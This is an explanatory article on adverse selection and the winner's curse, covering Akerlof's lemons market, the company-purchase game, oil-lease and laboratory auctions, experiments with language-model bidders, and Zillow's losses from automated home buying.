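# Adverse selection against AI purchasing and trading agents

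## How a buyer loses to someone who knows more

Adverse selection is the tendency of better-informed counterparties to accept an offer mainly when it is bad for whoever made it. The term comes from insurance, where the people most eager to buy a policy at a given premium are often those who expect to claim on it. It also affects anyone who buys from a better-informed seller, including buying agents, which are programs that choose, bid, negotiate or pay on behalf of a person or firm. These programs now buy houses, shares, advertising space and household goods. An agent may estimate prices correctly on average and still lose money, because sellers choose which of its offers to accept.

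### Akerlof's used cars

The standard account is Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) ranked as probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information. Someone who has driven a car for a year knows whether it is good or a "lemon". A buyer cannot tell, so good cars and lemons have to sell at the same price. In Akerlof's numerical model, every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so everyone would gain if all the cars were sold.

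In a dollar version of the model, cars are worth anything from $0 to $20,000 to their owners, with all values equally likely, and 50% more to buyers. The average car is worth $10,000 to its owner and $15,000 to a buyer, so buyers might start by offering $15,000. Owners who value their cars at more than that keep them. The cars still for sale are worth $7,500 on average to their owners and $11,250 to buyers, who lower their offer to $11,250. Owners who value their cars at more than $11,250 then leave the market, the average falls to $5,625, and buyers will offer no more than about $8,440. Each round removes the best remaining cars and cuts the price by another quarter, because at any price p the cars on offer are worth p/2 on average to their owners and only three-quarters of p to a buyer. Trade eventually ends, even though every car could be sold at a price that suits both sides.

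Whether a market collapses completely depends on the share of bad items and on how much buyers and sellers value each kind. *Persuasion in Lemons Markets* (Di Giovan Paolo and Higueras, 2025) gives the general condition: the price has to equal the average quality of the goods whose sellers are willing to sell at that price. In the paper's example, a bad item is worth 0 to buyers and a good one 1, while sellers want at least 1/8 for a bad item and 1/2 for a good one. If three-quarters of the items are bad, the average item is worth only 1/4 to buyers, so the sellers of good items withdraw. The remaining items are worthless to buyers, so nothing sells. If only half are bad, the average is 1/2, which is just enough for the sellers of good items to stay, and everything sells.

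The buyers in these models understand that the price they offer affects the quality of what sellers put up for sale, so they offer less or don't buy. They miss good deals but don't overpay for bad ones. Real buyers are often less careful about how their price affects quality.

### The company-purchase game

Samuelson and Bazerman (1984), in *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations*, modeled the problem as a game with a single offer. A buyer wants to take over a company whose shares are worth v each to the present owners, who know v. The buyer knows only that v is between $0 and $100, with every value equally likely, and that each share will be worth 1.5v under new management. The buyer offers one price per share, b. The owners accept if v is at most b, and otherwise there is no sale.

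Most people reason that the average company is worth $50 to its owners and $75 to the buyer, so an offer of, say, $60 should leave a profit for both. Both averages are correct. They are averages over all companies, though, and the buyer will not get all companies. Only owners with a v of $60 or less accept $60. Their companies are worth $30 on average as they stand and $45 to the buyer, who has paid $60 and is $15 down on every share. The same sum works for any offer up to $100: the company behind an acceptance is worth b/2 on average to its owners and 0.75b to the buyer, a loss of b/4. Since owners accept with probability b/100, the expected result of making the offer at all is

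b/100 × (0.75b − b) = −b²/400,

or minus $9 a share at $60. The best offer is zero.

Adverse selection sometimes has a milder effect. In another version of the game, the company is worth a flat $30 more to the buyer, whatever v is. An offer of $30 then succeeds 30% of the time and earns $15 on average when it does, and an offer of $60 breaks even on average. The buyer does better in this version because the $30 gain is the same for every company, whereas a 50% gain is smallest for the poor companies that the buyer is most likely to end up with.

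Most people bid too much in this game. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) reports the original results for 123 subjects who played without money at stake and 66 who played for cash. In both groups more than 90% made a positive offer, and most offers fell between $50 and $75. Playing for cash lowered the bids only a little. Practice did not help much either. Sheryl Weiner, Max Bazerman and John Carroll had 69 MBA students play 20 rounds for money, and showed them the true value and their profit or loss after every round. Five students learned to bid a dollar or less. The others showed no sign of learning, and the average bid rose slightly towards the end. This may be partly because the feedback is mixed. A buyer makes a profit whenever v falls between two-thirds of the offer and the offer itself, so a third of completed purchases are profitable even though the bidding policy loses money on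 average.

Samuelson and Bazerman's own explanation was that negotiators act as if the other side knew no more than they do. Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, tested this by removing the other side. Participants named a bid and then turned over one of 100 cards with values from 0 to 99. If the bid was at least as high as the card, they paid the bid and received one and a half times the card's value. The best bid was 0, but even with no owner to misjudge, average bids ranged from about 29 to 39, depending on the instructions and the order of play. The researchers then reduced the game to two possible values and offered 86 new people the equivalent bids as plain lotteries, with the odds and payoffs written out. About 80% now chose correctly. People seem to find it hard to consider in advance what they will have learned about the goods if their offer succeeds.

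*Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) models this mistake precisely. A "cursed" buyer correctly forecasts how often an offer will succeed but treats success as unrelated to value. In the $0 to $100 game, such a buyer expects a profit of b/100 × (75 − b) from a bid of b, and so bids $37.50. That is close to what Charness and Levin's participants bid and well below the $50 to $75 bids in the earlier experiments. The paper also revisits a 1994 experiment in which Charles Holt and Roger Sherman kept the 50% improvement and changed only the range of v. The same mistake led buyers to bid too high for some ranges and too low for others.

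| Range of v | Best bid | Bid that ignores what acceptance reveals |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 to $6.00 | $3.00 | $3.56 |
| $0.50 to $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.81 |
| $1.00 to $3.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |

The subjects overbid in the first of these settings and underbid in the second, by more than the cursed formula predicts, and bid about right in the third. This is awkward for designers of buying agents, because an instruction to cut every estimate by 15% would help in one market and make the agent miss good purchases in the next. The right correction depends on which sellers will accept each price, and the agent has to estimate that separately for each market.

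### Knowing the goods and knowing the agent

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) defines a reservation price as the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. In the company game, the owners' reservation price is v, which is what the buyer wants to find out, so their acceptance is bad news for the buyer.

Having an offer accepted is not always bad news for the buyer. Economists distinguish common values from private ones. A common value is the same for every bidder, but each can only estimate it. Thaler's example is the drilling rights to a tract of land with an unknown amount of oil under it. A private value differs between bidders, and each knows their own. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026), which trains programs on simulated takeover auctions, contrasts common-value bidders, who face the winner's curse, with private-value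 bidders, who do not. The curse is the loss bidders suffer when they forget that winning suggests their estimate was too high. A collector who knows exactly what a stamp is worth to her has no reason to lower that value when the dealer accepts her offer.

Even when both sides can see a product's quality, a buyer can pay far too much if the seller knows her limit. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who hopes to pay $500 for a product but would go to $1,000 if necessary. The user's agent needs the higher figure to decide when to accept and when to walk away, but a seller's agent that gets hold of it can push the price towards it. In such cases, the counterparty has an advantage because it knows the agent's budget, the rule the agent follows, or how the agent is likely to reply.

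An owner who knows the goods needs no cunning, because refusing every offer below v is enough to leave the buyer with the worst companies. Knowledge of the agent, by contrast, helps only a counterparty that acts on it, and language models (AI systems trained on text) have so far been uneven at this. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models haggle over cheap groceries, each against a copy of itself, and varied who knew whose reservation price. With all five, the uninformed side took most of the gain from the deal, although by standard game theory the informed side should. The buyer got 58% to 70% of the gain when only the seller knew both reservation prices, and the seller got 62% to 68% when only the buyer knew both. The uninformed side opened with ambitious demands, and the informed side gave way towards them. Samuelson and Bazerman had noticed something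 similar in people, where informed sellers who could name the price failed to make full use of what they knew.

It would be rash to count on that, partly because the groceries cost only a few dollars. Erdogan and colleagues also found that the effect of information varied a good deal across the ten newer and older models they tested. They scored bargaining on whether the agents reached a deal and how evenly they split the gain, with 1 for an equal split and 0 for no deal. When the agents learned each other's exact limits, rather than only whether a deal was possible, GPT-6 Sol's score rose from 0.71 to 0.83, while Grok 4.7's fell from 0.71 to 0.17.

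Both kinds of knowledge differ from fraud. Suppose a dealer sells a car with a worn gearbox. If he knows about the gearbox and keeps quiet, he knows the goods better. If he has found out that the buyer's program is authorised to spend $9,000, he knows the agent better. If he winds back the odometer, he supplies false information, and the buyer loses by believing it. Akerlof treats dishonesty as a separate problem, which drives away honest trade as well as taking money from cheated buyers. The owners in the company game say nothing false, since they only say yes or no. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' results also show a difference between knowing more and deceiving. A language model acting as judge rated the informed agents as misleading in every asymmetric condition, but outright lies were rare, and the misleading talk did not get the agents better prices.

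A difference in bargaining skill is distinct from a difference in information. Skill can decide how two parties split a gain even when both know its size. When the models in the grocery experiment knew both limits, buyers took 50% to 56% of the gain, and hidden information did not cause any unevenness in that split. In the company game, the buyer loses even though bargaining skill can't affect the result, since there is only one offer and one answer.

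### What automation changes

The laboratory buyer makes one offer to one owner. A buying agent more often keeps an offer open to anyone, which tends to attract the owners it would overpay. Suppose a program quotes prices for second-hand laptops that are $50 too high on half of them and $50 too low on the other half, so its average error is zero. If owners know what their laptops are worth and sell only when the quote is higher, the program buys only from the overpriced half and overpays by $50 each time. Over a thousand purchases it loses $50,000, which its average error across all quotes would not reveal. Firms that keep quotes open on stock exchanges run the same risk whenever news arrives before they can change a price.

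The experiments show that human buyers make mistakes too, but different ones, and few of them buy a thousand companies. A program applies one rule repeatedly, so a counterparty who works out the rule can plan around it. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017), a theoretical paper on repeated sales, shows how far a seller can take this. Its buyer uses a common type of learning method, which keeps a running total of what each possible bid has earned and nearly always picks the bid with the best total. The seller gives the item away during the first half of the run and then starts to charge for it.

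Suppose there are 600 rounds, the item is worth 25 cents to the buyer, and the price is zero for the first 300 rounds and $1 after that. The bid that buys the item gains $75 over the free rounds. From round 301 each purchase loses 75 cents, but the bid's total is still positive, so the program keeps buying for another 100 rounds, until the $75 is gone. By then it has paid $100 for 400 items worth $100 in total. The seller has taken the entire benefit without knowing anything special about the item or making a false statement. The paper proves that, with a more elaborate scheme, a seller can extract almost the full value from such a buyer over a long enough run, however the buyer's values are distributed.

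*Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to several competing buyers. The seller needs to know only the general type of learning rule the buyers use, not the exact algorithm. The proofs assume that the seller controls the terms of sale over many rounds. The 2017 paper suggests a possible defence, a learning rule that also checks whether the buyer would have done better by bidding as if it valued the item differently.

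A seller who doesn't know the agent's rule beforehand can often discover it by making offers. Suppose an agent's spending limit is between $0 and $1,000 and it answers every offer with a consistent yes or no. Ten offers are enough to find the limit to within a dollar, if each is set at the midpoint of the remaining range. A program may keep answering long after a human buyer would have lost patience or grown suspicious, and may answer any number of accounts, as long as the seller loses nothing by trying.

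Buying agents can test sellers in return, but the results may not last. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies Akerlof's argument to AI agents that hire other AI agents whose quality they cannot see. The remedies Akerlof lists, such as guarantees, brand names and licences, rely on the seller staying recognisably the same. A provider of AI services can replace the model behind an unchanged advertisement, so an agent that passed a careful test last week may do worse work today.

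## Language models bidding for items of uncertain value

Winning an auction can be bad news for a bidder because it means everyone else bid less, just as the owner's acceptance is bad news for the buyer in the company-purchase game. When several bidders independently estimate the value of an item that is worth the same to all of them, the highest estimate is usually too high even if the estimates are right on average, and the bidder who made it is the most likely to win. Oil companies noticed this more than 50 years ago, and the language models researchers have tested in similar auctions also bid too much.

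### Oil leases and laboratory auctions

Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield (Arco), described the problem in 1971. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, Arco wanted to avoid repeating a sale in which it had won every tract it bid on and strained its budget for a couple of years. The engineers noted that since 1950 the industry had earned less in the Gulf of Mexico than it would have from a local credit union. They also found that the highest serious bid for a tract was commonly 5 to 10 times the lowest. Thaler reports that at the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. On 77% of the tracts, the winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up.

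Gaps like these show that the companies disagreed widely, but the winners could still have made money. Walter Mead, Asbjorn Moseidjord and Philip Sorensen later followed 1,223 Gulf leases issued between 1954 and 1969 and found that 62% were dry and 22% made a profit. The average loss was about $192,000 per lease at a discount rate of 12.5%. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau studied the same sales with a real discount rate of 5% and other assumptions, and concluded that the companies made a profit overall. They also estimated what each of 18 frequent bidders would have earned if it had multiplied all its bids by a constant while its rivals' bids stayed the same. Twelve would have earned more by bidding less. The median of the most profitable multipliers was 0.68, and Texaco's was 0.15.

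The same researchers found that tracts with seven or more bidders lost money on average. A winner's curse could explain this, but Hendricks and his co-authors preferred another explanation, which Kagel and Levin (2001) describe in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*. Most tracts drew fewer than six bids, so a company might have allowed correctly for the rivals it expected and still overpaid when more turned up. *Uncertainty, Experience and the “Winner's Curse” in OCS Lease Bidding* found that individual firms bid less when a parcel attracted more bidders, at least in a region where values were very uncertain, which suggests that some companies adjusted in the right direction.

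*Bidding in Common-Value Auctions with an Unknown Number of Competitors* (Lauermann and Speit, 2023) shows that not knowing the number of rivals also changes what a bidder should infer from winning. A low bid wins mainly when there are few rivals, and beating one or two rivals is much weaker evidence of an overestimate than beating ten. Lauermann and Speit call this effect a "winner's blessing". It matters for buying agents because they often bid without knowing how many others are interested.

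In a laboratory, the experimenter knows what the item is worth. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and paper clips, each worth $8, to MBA students. The students' guesses averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. Critics could still blame the overbidding on inexperience, so Kagel and Levin ran series of auctions in which bidders saw all the bids and the true value after every round. They drew the value at random from a known range and gave each bidder a private estimate, or signal, that was off by no more than a known amount.

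In the first nine auctions, inexperienced bidders lost $2.57 per auction on average, when equilibrium bidding would have earned them $1.90. (In an equilibrium, no bidder can do better by changing strategy alone.) Forty percent of them went bankrupt. Among bidders who had already been through at least one such experiment, winners in groups of three or four made $4.32 on average, against a predicted $7.48. In groups of six or seven, they lost $0.54, against a predicted profit of $4.82. Managers from construction firms, who bid for contracts for a living, did no better than students.

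### The correction for winning

The size of the necessary correction follows from where the highest signal tends to fall. Let v be the true value and ε the noise bound, the most by which a signal can be wrong. If every error between −ε and +ε is equally likely, n signals split the interval from v − ε to v + ε into n + 1 gaps, which are equal on average and 2ε/(n + 1) wide. The highest signal is one gap below the top, so on average it equals

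v + ε − 2ε/(n + 1) = v + ((n − 1)/(n + 1)) × ε.

A bidder with signal x who expects to win only by having the highest signal should therefore value the item at

x − ((n − 1)/(n + 1)) × ε.

With four bidders the correction is 3/5 of the noise bound ε, and with seven it is 6/8. If ε is $20 and the winning bidder's signal is $100, the item is worth $88 on average when the winner has beaten three rivals and $85 when the winner has beaten six.

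A bidder who offers that much only breaks even, so it does better to bid even lower, as bidders with private values also do when the winner pays its own bid. In equilibrium, the two reductions add up to almost the whole noise bound, and the bid is about $80 with either four or seven bidders. Of the $20 reduction, the correction for winning is $12 with four bidders and $15 with seven, and the rest is the winner's expected profit. The experienced subjects erred by bidding more aggressively in larger groups, where the margin for error is smaller.

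The formula applies only to signals at least ε above the lowest possible value and at least ε below the highest, because closer to either end, the limits of the range give the bidder extra information about the item's value. Most of the signals in Kagel and Levin's experiments met that condition.

### Five models in the same auctions

*Learning from Synthetic Labs* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests language models in the classic auction experiments. The September 2026 revision compares GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the small Llama-3-8B, and GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. The auctions include sealed-bid auctions, in which the winner pays either its own bid (first-price) or the runner-up's (second-price), and clock auctions, in which the price rises until only one bidder is left.

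Each simulated bidder gets a name, the rules and an instruction to maximize its expected profit. It writes a plan of up to 100 words and then a bid. In the common-value auctions, the prompt gives the range of possible values and the size of the noise, and states that the item is worth the same to everyone. A model could work out the full correction for the winner's curse from this, but the prompt does not mention that winning gives a bidder information about the item's value.

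The table gives the average distance between the bids and the theoretical benchmark, in percent. Shah and colleagues derived the human figures from published experiments.

| Bidder | Private value, first-price | Private value, second-price | Common value, first-price | Common value, second-price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 24.8 | 5.6 | 47.6 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 8.7 | 60.0 | 40.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1 | 9.7 | 54.1 | 27.2 |
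| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1 | 3.0 | 59.5 | 30.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2 | 54.9 | 53.7 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1 | 0.2 | 30.2 | 14.8 |

GPT-5-mini bids almost perfectly when it is given its own value for the item. In the clock auctions, it stated the best strategy instead of going through the price steps. With common values it still makes substantial errors, though smaller ones than the other models. The private-value and common-value columns use different scales, so its errors of 0.1% and 30.2% can't be compared directly. Small differences between the older models may not mean much, since GPT-4o's error in the first-price common-value auctions fell from 60% to 39% and 43% when the researchers changed the setting that controls how random its answers are.

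Shah and colleagues report winners' profits by number of bidders only for GPT-4o:

| Bidders | First-price: mean profit | First-price: winners in profit | Second-price: mean profit | Second-price: winners in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −$2.54 | 24% | $1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −$4.40 | 6% | $0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −$5.46 | 4% | −$2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −$5.55 | 0% | −$2.83 | 12% |

Losses grow with the number of bidders, as they did for people. They are smaller in second-price auctions because the runner-up, who sets the price, usually has a less extreme signal. On average, the second-highest signal is two gaps below the top of the interval, so it exceeds the true value by (n − 3)/(n + 1) of the noise bound ε. If everyone bid their signal and ε were $20, the winner of a first-price auction would lose an average of $12 against three rivals and $15 against six, compared with $4 and $10 in a second-price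 auction.

### Cursed equilibrium

Economists often describe the human mistake with cursed equilibrium, a model Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2005. Like the cursed buyer in the company-purchase game, a cursed bidder correctly uses its own signal but expects an item to be worth the same whether or not it wins.

The model allows for degrees of the mistake, with a parameter χ that runs from 0 for a fully rational bidder to 1 for a fully cursed one. In the auctions above, a bidder with the highest signal x values the item at

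x − (1 − χ) × ((n − 1)/(n + 1)) × ε.

With a signal of $100, a noise bound of $20 and seven bidders, a rational bidder expects the item to be worth $85 if they win, a half-cursed bidder expects $92.50 and a fully cursed one expects $100.

The "equilibrium" half of the model is harder to defend. It assumes that bidders have correct beliefs about how others bid, presumably from experience, but have not learned from that same experience that winning is costly. Cohen and Li drop the assumption of correct beliefs and keep only the faulty inference, which suits bidders who are new to a market. They cite a 2025 experiment by Nagel and colleagues in which subjects bid against computer players that copied the subjects' own earlier behavior. The results are evidence against the idea that cursed bidders hold false beliefs about how their opponents behave. The bidders seem instead to draw the wrong inferences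 from that behavior.

A language model that knows auction theory but does not apply it unprompted might make the same mistake. However, a cursed bidder by definition still uses everything it knows about the item's value before the auction starts, and GPT-4o may not have done so.

### What GPT-4o's losses measure

Shah and colleagues describe using common values between $20 and $29 and noise of up to $20 in either direction. With that much noise, every possible value is equally likely to produce any given signal from $9 to $40. A signal of $15, for example, is as likely if the item is worth $20 as if it is worth $29. More than three-quarters of all signals fall between $9 and $40. A bidder who receives one of them learns nothing about the item's value and should still value it at $24.50, the middle of the range.

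The simple correction cannot be right here, because it requires a signal that is both at least $40 and at most $9, which is impossible. If the highest of seven signals is $36, the correction puts the value at $21, but a bidder who accounts for both the range and the fact of winning should estimate about $23.30. If the highest signal is $45, the correction gives $30, which is more than the item can be worth, and the proper estimate is about $26.80.

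The appendix that reports GPT-4o's losses does not restate the range or the noise. If both were unchanged, the average winning bid was about $27 with four bidders and about $30 with six or seven. The item would then be worth at most $29, so a bidder who paid attention to the range would not offer $30.

GPT-4o would have lost much less if its only mistake had been ignoring what winning implies. Bidders who make only that mistake use the range correctly and bid their full estimate. Most of them bid $24.50, and only those with signals above $40 bid more. The winner loses about $0.60 on average with four bidders and about $0.90 with seven. GPT-4o's first-price losses were more than four times as large in both cases. With these parameters, then, most of its loss came from neglecting the prior (what it knew about the value before it saw its signal), and it seems to have treated a nearly uninformative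 signal as a serious estimate.

It probably also failed to consider that winning suggests the bidder's signal was too high. With a noise bound of $20, the highest signal is too high by $12 on average with four bidders and by $15 with seven. If the highest signal always won, subtracting the actual losses from these figures suggests that winners bid about $9 below their signals in both cases. Bidders who understood what winning implies would have bid further below their signals in the larger groups. This calculation depends on the size of the noise but not on the range of values.

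If the appendix used a much wider range, as Kagel and Levin did, the models' failure to consider that winning suggests their estimate was too high could explain all of the losses. Running the same prompts with a wide and a narrow range would settle this. The answer matters in practice because a firm can use a fixed limit to stop an agent from bidding more than an item could possibly be worth, but a limit won't stop plausible bids that are too high given that winning means beating six rivals.

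GPT-5-mini's remaining error raises a similar doubt. Shah and colleagues call their common-value benchmark profit-based in one place, but they calculate it in an appendix on the human data from an equilibrium formula that doesn't hold near the ends of the range. If they scored the models with that formula on values from $20 to $29, a model that used the range correctly would have looked wrong. The 30% therefore shows that GPT-5-mini departed from the benchmark, but not how much money it would have lost.

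The human evidence on this point is also somewhat mixed. *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) compares ordinary common-value auctions with strategically equivalent ones where the uncertainty is about a probability instead of a value. People overbid substantially in the common-value auctions but bid close to equilibrium when the uncertainty was about a probability. The paper attributes the difference to how subjects estimated the item's worth, not to how they bid once they had an estimate.

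### Other tests of language models

*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium*, a 2026 conference paper, tests ChatGPT and DeepSeek agents in common-value auctions. Both shade their bids somewhat, but when their estimates are high, they still bid too aggressively and suffer the winner's curse. When their estimates are low, they make little allowance for the chance that those estimates are too low. Estimates near the top of the range of possible values tend to be too high and those near the bottom too low, so a bidder that ignored the range would make both mistakes.

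The paper also finds that seeing the results of earlier auctions makes the winner's curse less severe. Shah and colleagues saw no such improvement when GPT-4o played 15 rounds, but those were private-value auctions, in which a bidder doesn't need to learn what winning implies about the item's value. The paper also finds that the equilibrium bid may no longer be the best reply when opponents overbid. A careful bidder facing reckless rivals wins mostly when those rivals have all received low signals, so the win is a worse sign about the item's value than a win against other careful bidders.

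Calculation is probably not the main obstacle for newer models. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) gave six small reasoning models the estimated chance of winning at each possible bid and compared their choices with those of an exact calculator. Much of the models' shortfall came from a limit on the length of their reasoning. When they had enough room to finish, five of the six achieved 91% to 100% of the calculator's advantage over a model that did no reasoning. But the models were given their estimates, and the experiment did not test the difficult step in a common-value auction, which is realizing that the estimate of the item's value has to change if the bid wins.

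GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, and stronger models might make the correction without help. A convincing test would vary the number of rivals and the range of values separately, and check whether the bids change by the right amount each time.

### When the seller reveals what it knows

An agent that overbids for lack of information might do better if the seller supplied some. In 1982, Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber showed that when bidders make no mistakes, a seller who commits to publishing everything it knows, good or bad, earns at least as much on average as one who publishes nothing. They assumed that bidders' signals are "affiliated", which roughly means that a high signal for one bidder makes high signals for the others more likely.

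Publishing bad news as well as good raises the seller's revenue because bidders profit from private information, and the announcement makes that information less valuable. In the example with a noise bound of $20 and four bidders, the winner's signal is $12 too high on average. In equilibrium, the winner bids about $20 below that signal, and so pays an average of about $8 less than the item is worth. With seven bidders, the discount is $5. If the seller publishes the exact value, everyone bids that value and the discount disappears. A rough appraisal also reduces the discount, though by less. It encourages bidders with low signals to bid more, which forces the leader to compete with them.

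Publishing information about an item's value lowers the seller's revenue when bidders suffer from the winner's curse. GPT-4o's winners overpaid by $5.55 on average in the first-price auctions with seven bidders, so publishing the true value would have cost the seller that amount. Kagel and Levin found that, with human bidders, public information raised revenue in small groups, where the winners were making money, and lowered it in large groups, where they were not. An open ascending auction also gives bidders information, because they see the prices at which others drop out, and the encyclopedia entry *Winner's Curse* reports that it has the same effect.

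Milgrom and Weber's theory also predicts that a second-price auction earns the seller at least as much as a first-price one, because the price depends on the runner-up's information as well as the winner's. With GPT-4o bidding, the seller instead earned more from the first-price format, by $3.84 per auction with four bidders and $2.72 with seven, because GPT-4o didn't lower its bids enough when it had to pay its own bid.

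*InfoBid* (2025) offers a way to study such choices by simulation. Its GPT-4o bidders compete for advertising space and receive exact valuations, approximate ones that group several cases together, or a random mixture. A seller who could tell that its customers used agents like these would have a reason to prefer first-price auctions and to withhold an honest appraisal.

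## Zillow's automated home purchases

The property-listing company Zillow used a pricing program to buy homes from 2018 to 2021 and lost nearly $900 million, as the economist Tomasz Piskorski notes in an article for Columbia Business School. It was one of several "instant buyers", or iBuyers, which make quick cash offers online to home sellers. As in the company-purchase game, the seller knows more than the buyer about what is being sold. But many owners need to move soon and will accept a low price for a quick sale, so an instant buyer has a chance of making money.

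### How an instant buyer works

The owner describes the home on the company's website. An automated valuation model estimates its price from recent sales and from features such as floor area, age and location, and the company makes a cash offer within hours. If the owner is interested, the company briefly inspects the home and may lower the offer to cover repairs. It then buys the home, does any light repairs and lists it for sale in the usual way.

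*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) uses property records to estimate what this service costs. Ordinary listings that ended in a sale took 91 days on average, and many listings never sold. Owners who sold to an instant buyer avoided the wait but received 3.6% less than other buyers paid for similar homes, or about $9,000 on an average house. They also paid a service fee of roughly 6.5% to 7.5%, while estate agents typically charged 6% or less. The companies held a home for about 100 days and resold it for about 5% more than they had paid. They also collected the fee but had to pay for staff, interest, repairs and property tax, so overvaluing homes by a few percent could eliminate their profit.

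### Which owners accept

Suppose a company's program values each of 100 similar homes at $300,000. Half are worth $320,000 because their owners have looked after them, and half are worth $280,000 because of damp, noisy neighbors or some other problem the program can't detect. The estimates are right on average. After the discount and the fee, the company offers each owner $270,000. An owner who instead lists the home and pays an agent 6% gets $300,800 for a better home or $263,200 for a worse one. In each group, one owner in five needs to move urgently and will take the offer anyway.

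All 50 owners of worse homes accept, because $270,000 is more than they would get from a listing. Among the owners of better homes, only the 10 in a hurry to sell accept. The company so ends up with 60 homes worth about $286,700 on average, $13,300 less than it thought. If repairs, interest, tax and resale cost $24,000 per home, it loses about $7,300 on each purchase instead of making the $6,000 it expected.

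Now suppose the company offers $262,000. Patient owners of worse homes do slightly better by listing, so only the 20 urgent owners sell. Half of them have better homes, so the average value is back to $300,000, and the company makes $14,000 on each home. The lower offer turns a total loss of $440,000 into a profit of $280,000, but the company buys only a third as many homes. If the offer falls so far that urgent owners of better homes list too, the company will buy only worse homes.

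Even owners who know of no defect can select against the company by taking the best of several offers. If two instant buyers value a $300,000 home independently, and each is equally likely to be $10,000 too high or too low, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four. The higher estimate averages $305,000, which is another example of the winner's curse. Ordinary buyers who have walked through the house have a similar effect, because they outbid the company when its estimate is too low and leave it the homes it has overvalued.

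### Which homes instant buyers choose

Buchak and colleagues studied home sales from 2013 to 2018 in Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and Gwinnett County, near Atlanta. Instant buyers' share of sales in Phoenix grew from about 1% in 2015 to 6% in 2018. To find out which homes are hard for a program to value, the researchers fitted a simple pricing formula to sales from 2006 to 2012, before instant buyers existed, and looked at which kinds of home it priced least accurately. They then checked which homes instant buyers later bought.

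The companies mostly bought fairly new houses on modest plots, for $100,000 to $250,000. They bought none of the quarter of homes that were hardest to value, and among the homes they did buy, they earned the lowest returns on those that were harder to value. They also avoided homes with less than a 20% chance of selling within three months, though the owners of these homes presumably had the most to gain from an instant sale. The formula explained over 80% of the variation in the prices instant buyers paid and received, but only 68% in other sales. Other buyers apparently consider things a formula misses, such as the view or a neglected house next door.

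This evidence of adverse selection is indirect, since it mainly shows what the companies avoided. Buchak and colleagues argue that the 3.6% discount instant buyers got was not simply due to worse homes, because the companies did little renovation and still resold the homes for 1.6% more than similar ones. Hidden defects therefore don't seem to have hurt the companies much in those years, at least among the homes they chose to buy.

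To measure how much each difficulty matters, the researchers built a model of a housing market and fitted it to the data. In the model, homeowners can own only one home at a time, some are in a hurry to move, and some homes need repairs that the instant buyer may miss. The table shows the model's estimates of the instant buyer's share of sales.

| Instant buyer | Share of sales |
|---|---|
| As in the data: closes in 15 days, values homes fairly accurately | about 5% |
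| Takes 90 days to close | 0% |
| Takes 10 days longer to close, equally accurate | below 1% |
| Closes in 15 days, values homes poorly | below 2% |
| Rents homes out while trying to sell them | about 14% |

Speed matters most because nearly all the owners who sell to the instant buyer in the model are in a hurry. Speed also limits how much the company can learn about a home. Hidden repairs cost only $1,490 in the fitted model, but margins are so thin that small mistakes matter. In Piskorski's article, a valuation error of just over 5% of a home's value is enough to make the companies' market share collapse.

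While a house waits to be resold, it earns no rent, which the researchers put at roughly $700 a month, and a leaking roof may do a lot of damage before anyone notices. To cover these costs, the company has to offer less. Owners of good homes then become less willing to sell to it, so more of its purchases have hidden defects.

Instant buyers also do badly when homes sell very quickly. When the researchers cut the typical selling time to about 30 days, the company's market share fell almost to zero. About 80% of the homes it bought after judging them sound had hidden problems. Owners of good homes had little reason to accept a discount when they could sell almost as quickly on the open market.

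In a newer version of the study, Buchak and colleagues compare houses with cars. Cars are more alike and easier to value, and a dealer can move them to wherever there are buyers. These differences may explain why dealers have long been common in the used-car market, Akerlof's example of adverse selection, but rare in housing.

### The rise and fall of Zillow Offers

When Zillow closed its home-buying service, Zillow Offers, it said it had always been clear that the business "would only become consistently profitable at scale", according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. Zillow was buying on a large scale by the third quarter of 2021, when it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021).

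In October 2021, Zillow stopped signing new purchase contracts and blamed a labor shortage. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that it soon became clear the company had also overpaid for homes. On November 1, news emerged that Zillow was offering about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion. The next day, it announced that it would close its home-buying service. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". Blake (2021), in *Zillow to kill its iBuying program*, reported the loss of about 1,605 of 6,420 jobs.

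Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million in its third-quarter results, because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for. The home-buying operation as a whole lost more than $380 million that quarter. Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had not yet bought. According to RISMedia (2021), it held about 9,800 homes at the time and had agreed to buy another 8,200.

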